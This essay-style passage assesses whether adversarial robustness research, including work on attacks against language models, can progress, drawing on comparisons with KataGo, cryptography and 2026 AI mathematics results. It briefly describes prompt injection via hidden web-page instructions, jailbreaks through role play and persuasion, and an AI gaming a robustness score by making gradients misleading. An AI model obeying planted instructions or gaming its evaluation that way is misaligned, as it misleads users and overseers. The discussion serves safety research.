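Some of the gloomiest assessments come from researchers who have spent years testing defenses. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Carlini and Tramèr, is the conference version of a 2025 paper that called robustness to small pixel changes a "toy" problem. Its title is blunter than the earlier one and includes the claim that research on attacks against large language models "Is Not Making Any Progress".

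According to this argument, researchers working on image classifiers had a clear goal, a limited attacker and errors that were easy to count. If they could not solve the problem under those favorable conditions, they should expect to do worse on language models, where the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Adversarial training is harder to apply to language models than to image classifiers because it needs an attack that reliably finds damaging changes, as PGD does for images. Text is made of separate words, so an attacker can't shift it slightly in the direction of the gradient. When Rando and colleagues wrote, the best attacks came from people who used role play, long conversations and other forms of persuasion, while automated search mostly produced gibberish. Developers therefore trained their models mainly against attacks they already knew.

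Some of the new problems also give the attacker more power. Developers who release a model's weights may want the model to stay harmless even after someone retrains it. The image benchmarks never allowed retraining, because an attacker could simply train the classifier to give wrong answers.

Other problems have a clear goal but no limit on the attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI assistant will read, such as a web page. Researchers can check whether the assistant then sent an email it shouldn't have, but they can't try every text that might make it do so.

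Evaluation is harder partly because researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a defense filters answers with a model similar to the judge, both will miss the same harmful answers, and the defense can get a nearly perfect score. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* adds that such judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

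The same paper explains why an old check for faulty tests no longer works. The check was that an attack without limits should always succeed. Automated attacks on language models often failed even with no limits on the attacker and no defense in the model, so researchers could not tell from a failed attack whether the test was sound.

Rando and colleagues also respond to more hopeful views, such as some researchers' claim that the work looks less tidy only because the field has finally turned to real security problems. Researchers could have set artificial limits on text, such as a prefix of fixed length, but mostly chose not to. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating a real weakness is valuable when the harm is clear and immediate, but they think narrow, well-defined problems are more productive for scientific understanding.

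Jailbreaks, which are texts written to get past a model's safeguards, may also be easier to prevent than errors in classifying images. A classifier has to answer "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, whereas a language model only has to refuse to explain how to build explosives, whatever the context. But an attacker can ask for the same knowledge in many forms, including a series of harmless-looking questions. Some defenses check a model's internal values for signs of a forbidden answer. Similar detectors for adversarial images seemed to work until researchers designed attacks to evade them.

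Another suggestion is to surround a model with filters and other safeguards that make failure less likely. Rando and colleagues accept that this has protected users but object that outsiders can't rigorously test a complicated and partly secret system. Their objection concerns how much anyone can know about the system's security and doesn't show that the system is insecure. A company might reasonably prefer protection it can't fully measure to no protection.

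Many people in the field think they are already making progress, because newer language models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues reply that typical attacks may be failing more often while the worst case has barely improved. Their warning is fair, but it also weakens the claim in their title, because it is hard to show that worst-case security has not improved if nobody can measure it well.

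The inference from images to language models has another weakness. Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers can't make progress on carefully limited problems, there is little hope for broader ones. But researchers did make progress on the image problem, raising robust accuracy by nearly 30 points without solving it. Rando and colleagues also recommend working on narrower problems, which would make little sense if they thought effort was useless. Their argument is best read as a claim that more work of the current kind on language models would achieve little.

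### What if the effort were much larger?

People choosing among research problems often ask how crowded a problem is and how tractable it is, meaning how much extra work would accomplish. Robustness to small changes in images is crowded, and its modest progress suggests low to medium tractability. That rating is reasonable for the amounts and kinds of work researchers have tried, but it may not hold if either changes a lot.

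Strong incentives could produce far more work on robustness than the past decade of mostly academic research. Few companies have lost money to adversarial examples, so few have paid for better defenses. If easily fooled AI systems came to run a large part of the economy, the possible losses could justify spending as much on robustness as the world now spends on all information security. AI systems that do research could also greatly lower the cost of running experiments and developing new ideas.

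Attackers would also have stronger incentives and cheaper research. If both sides improve at the same rate, the balance between them might not change, however much they spend. Defenders would gain more only if there is a defense that is hard to find but very hard to break once found. A solution would also come late if AI systems had already taken over important work, since those systems would have been open to attack in the meantime.

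Making a system more capable does not reliably make it robust. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. Training the opponent took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, but the opponent won 97 percent of their games. Letting KataGo search further ahead before each move helped, but a later opponent still won 76 percent of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Go should have been a favorable case, since such programs are trained specifically to withstand an opponent.

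Researchers could put much more effort into improving robust accuracy. That possibility is a good reason not to assume that progress will continue at its past rate indefinitely, but it isn't evidence that the extra effort would succeed.

### How much should a slow record change one's mind?

A simple calculation with invented numbers can help answer this by showing which assumptions matter. Suppose that more effort either would or would not help with a problem, and that someone thinks the two are equally likely before looking at any results. Suppose also that the probability of a slow record like this one is 0.2 if more effort would help and 0.7 if it would not.

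Of 200 such problems, 100 would yield to effort and 100 would resist it. Slow records would appear in 20 of those that yield and 70 of those that resist, so 70 of the 90 problems with slow records would resist effort. The slow record therefore raises the probability that this problem resists effort from 50 to 78 percent.

Now suppose that researchers had misdirected their work on half of the problems. Misdirected work would probably produce a slow record whether or not the problem yields to effort, say with a probability of 0.7 in both cases. Of the 100 problems that yield, 35 of the 50 with misdirected work would have slow records, as would 10 of the other 50. That makes 45 slow records instead of 20, so the probability that a problem with a slow record resists effort is 70/115, or 61 percent.

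The starting belief matters as well:

| Belief that the problem resists effort, before seeing the record | After a slow record, if the work was well directed | After a slow record, if half the work may have been misdirected |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 54% | 34% |
| 50% | 78% | 61% |
| 75% | 91% | 82% |

Whether past work was well directed could affect a funding decision. Suppose that a new research program has a 50 percent chance of success if the problem responds to effort and a 2 percent chance if it doesn't. If those two cases seemed equally likely before accounting for the slow returns, the program's overall chance of success is now 13 percent if past work was well directed and 21 percent if half of it may have been misdirected. Either chance could justify funding the program if success were valuable enough.

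There is good evidence that much of the work was misdirected. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* argues that the field's lack of progress came largely from a narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers without rigorous testing. Later tests broke many of the defenses, so those defenses gave other researchers little to build on.

The timing of the gains makes poor testing a less convincing explanation for slow progress. Robust accuracy rose fastest between 2017 and 2020, when testing was at its worst, and slowed after AutoAttack and RobustBench gave researchers a common test. Researchers may have found the easy improvements first. But the work on adversarial training after 2020 was fairly well directed, so misdirected effort explains its smaller gains less well than it explains the broken defenses of earlier years.

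Misdirected work may also result from the problem itself. If a defense is hard to test, some researchers will be misled by their results, and more researchers would produce more misleading results. Carlini and others explained the common mistakes in 2018, but researchers were still making them in 2020 and 2024. If the difficulty of testing causes misdirected work, the 61 percent figure overstates the benefit of more work of the same kind, though not of work that comes with better tests.

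The calculation also assumes that a problem either yields to effort or resists it. The CIFAR-10 record fits a third description at least as well. Robust accuracy rose each time researchers found better training images or used much more computation, but each gain was limited. A problem like that does yield to effort, and the practical question is how much effort each gain takes.

### Cryptography also failed for a long time

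People have used ciphers for thousands of years, and for most of that time skilled codebreakers could read them. In the Second World War, each side broke some of the other's ciphers. The Data Encryption Standard appeared in 1975, and attackers could break it by 1999. Its successor, AES, became a standard in 2001, and nobody has published a practical attack on it. Someone in 1945 could have concluded from the long run of broken ciphers that a secure one was impossible, and they would have been wrong.

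Cryptography is a useful counterexample to the claim that repeated failure proves a problem hopeless, but it had an advantage that image classification lacks. DES failed mainly because its keys were too short. A 56-bit DES key has about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible values, few enough for late-1990s computers to search. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸. Each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try and adds almost nothing to the defender's work.

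Researchers know of no way to raise the robust accuracy of classifiers quickly by putting in more effort. According to the scaling law for CIFAR-10, doubling the computation of the record training run would add only about 0.8 points of robust accuracy if the images stayed the same. The defender has to compute an attack on every training image, while an attacker needs only a modest number of gradient steps to fool the finished network on many images.

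Cryptographers could also choose what their systems depend on. Many systems rest on a hardness assumption, which is a belief that some calculation, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, would take impossibly long. If the calculation turns out to be too easy, designers can look for another. People who build image classifiers don't have this choice, because they have to work with cats and dogs as they appear in photographs.

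Hardness assumptions in cryptography are inferred from slow progress. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers, and cryptographers assume it is largely because many able people have failed to find a fast method. That is reasonable evidence, but someone could still find one.

Ordinary software is a closer comparison, because it also has to do a useful job that its designers can't freely change. METR's *Q* (2026), a note on how far AI has sped up discovery, examined how quickly people find security flaws. AI was credited with finding most of the additional flaws disclosed in 2026 in two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL. Databases of flaws that attackers are known to exploit grew much more slowly than databases of all known flaws.

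Finding a flaw in software usually helps the defender, since a programmer can repair it once and the repair lasts. An adversarial example is much less helpful, because after the network trains on that one image, many other small changes to the image can still fool it. Adversarial training therefore has to make new examples throughout. More effort spent on finding weaknesses would improve software more directly than classifiers.

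### Mathematics in 2026

Recent results in mathematics are stronger evidence that people can fail to solve a problem for a long time before it is solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

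The best-known case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It states that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on the center line of a vertical strip. Until October 2026, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. Then an OpenAI model proved that there are none within an eighth of the strip's width from either edge. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with the company's Claude models. Extrapolating from the previous 167 years would not have predicted this proof.

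According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the October proof includes a new technique, but the paper presenting the proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Similarly, though on a smaller scale, Gowal and colleagues raised the record for robust accuracy by more than six points in 2020 by testing and combining existing choices. In both cases, the problem had seemed resistant partly because nobody had yet done this work.

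A problem can be open even though few people have tried hard to solve it. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that lists the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of them obscure. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved", but some had been solved years earlier without anyone updating the list. djbinder largely avoided this difficulty by ranking problems according to how often papers mention them.

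Measuring the speed of a whole field is also difficult. In August 2026, before most of the famous results, METR said faster discovery in mathematics was likely but hard to benchmark. The number of new preprints had doubled in some areas in less than a year, but that count didn't measure their value. Counts of papers on adversarial examples don't measure the value of those papers either.

Even when many solutions arrive suddenly, many individual problems still have a low chance of being solved. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and in October published results on 372 of them. According to Leech and colleagues, 63 percent of these results were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. Full solutions therefore came to about 6 percent of the problems attempted. Among djbinder's 100 most-discussed problems, 68 were still open. These rates are far higher than anyone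 had reason to expect from human work, but they don't imply that a particular hard problem will be solved next.

An AI system can also test a mathematical idea by reasoning about it, which takes little computation. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical result in the October release cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Testing an idea for a more robust classifier requires a training run. Repeating the CIFAR-10 record run would take one chip about 900 hours, and smaller tests can mislead because some changes help only when a network is large and trained on many images. AI researchers could suggest ideas much faster than anyone could try them at full scale.

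The most important difference is in how people check the answer. A computer can verify a proof written in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, step by step. The check doesn't depend on how clever the prover was or how many attempts failed. OpenAI supplied a complete Lean proof for 42 percent of the 372 results. People still need to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but this can be quick. The statement of the October result on the zeta function is nine lines long.

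No similar check exists for a defense that researchers measure by attacking it, because a failed attack doesn't prove that an image is safe. An AI system told to raise the AutoAttack score could do so by making a network more robust or by making its gradients misleading. Human designers have often made gradients misleading by accident.

When a robustness test is unreliable, more effort can produce more false advances. Suppose that out of every 1,000 new designs, one is more robust and ten only appear to be because of flaws in the test. Trying a million designs would produce 11,000 apparent advances, 10,000 of them false, and the designs with the highest scores might be the most misleading. In contrast, a reliable proof checker would reject false proofs however many the system produced.

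One remedy is to put as much automated effort into attack as into defense. If AI agents that attack new designs caught nine of the ten misleading ones in the example, half of the remaining apparent advances would be real. But a better attack could still break a design that survives.

AI's success in mathematics is most relevant to certified defenses, because a separate program can check each certificate, much as Lean checks a proof. An AI system could therefore search for networks with higher certified accuracy without being rewarded for networks that seem robust only because the attacks used to test them are weak. However, certified accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget is only about 42 percent, so this approach starts far behind adversarial training.

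### Difficulty depends partly on the method

Some of the difficulty of robust classification will remain however much work researchers do. If an altered picture no longer shows a horse, more research will not make "horse" the right answer. Nor will more work on randomized smoothing overturn the theorem that limits it under the ℓ∞ budget. But each of these limits applies to a particular goal or technique, so researchers can sometimes get around it by changing the goal or technique.

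Other estimates of difficulty have changed quickly. The scaling law that Debenedetti and colleagues fitted in 2023 was out of date within four months, mostly because Bartoldson and colleagues had more and better training images. The later estimate that matching human accuracy would take 10³⁰ operations assumes a particular kind of network and training method, and another method might need a very different number.

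A tractability rating should therefore specify the goal, the kind of work and the resources available, and people should revise it when any of these changes. For robustness to small changes in CIFAR-10 images, another variation on the training loss is unlikely to help much, while better training images have raised robust accuracy several times. The prospects for a fundamentally different method are unknown, because the failures of current methods are only weak evidence about it.

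A large, well-directed effort would provide much better evidence. It would use big networks and plenty of training images, try many different methods, and pay independent attackers to break the results. Little of the work so far has been like this. In the invented example, someone who allowed for misdirected work put the probability that the problem resists effort at 61 percent. With the same probabilities as before for well-directed work, slow progress from the new effort would raise that figure to 84 percent, and quick progress would lower it to 37 percent.
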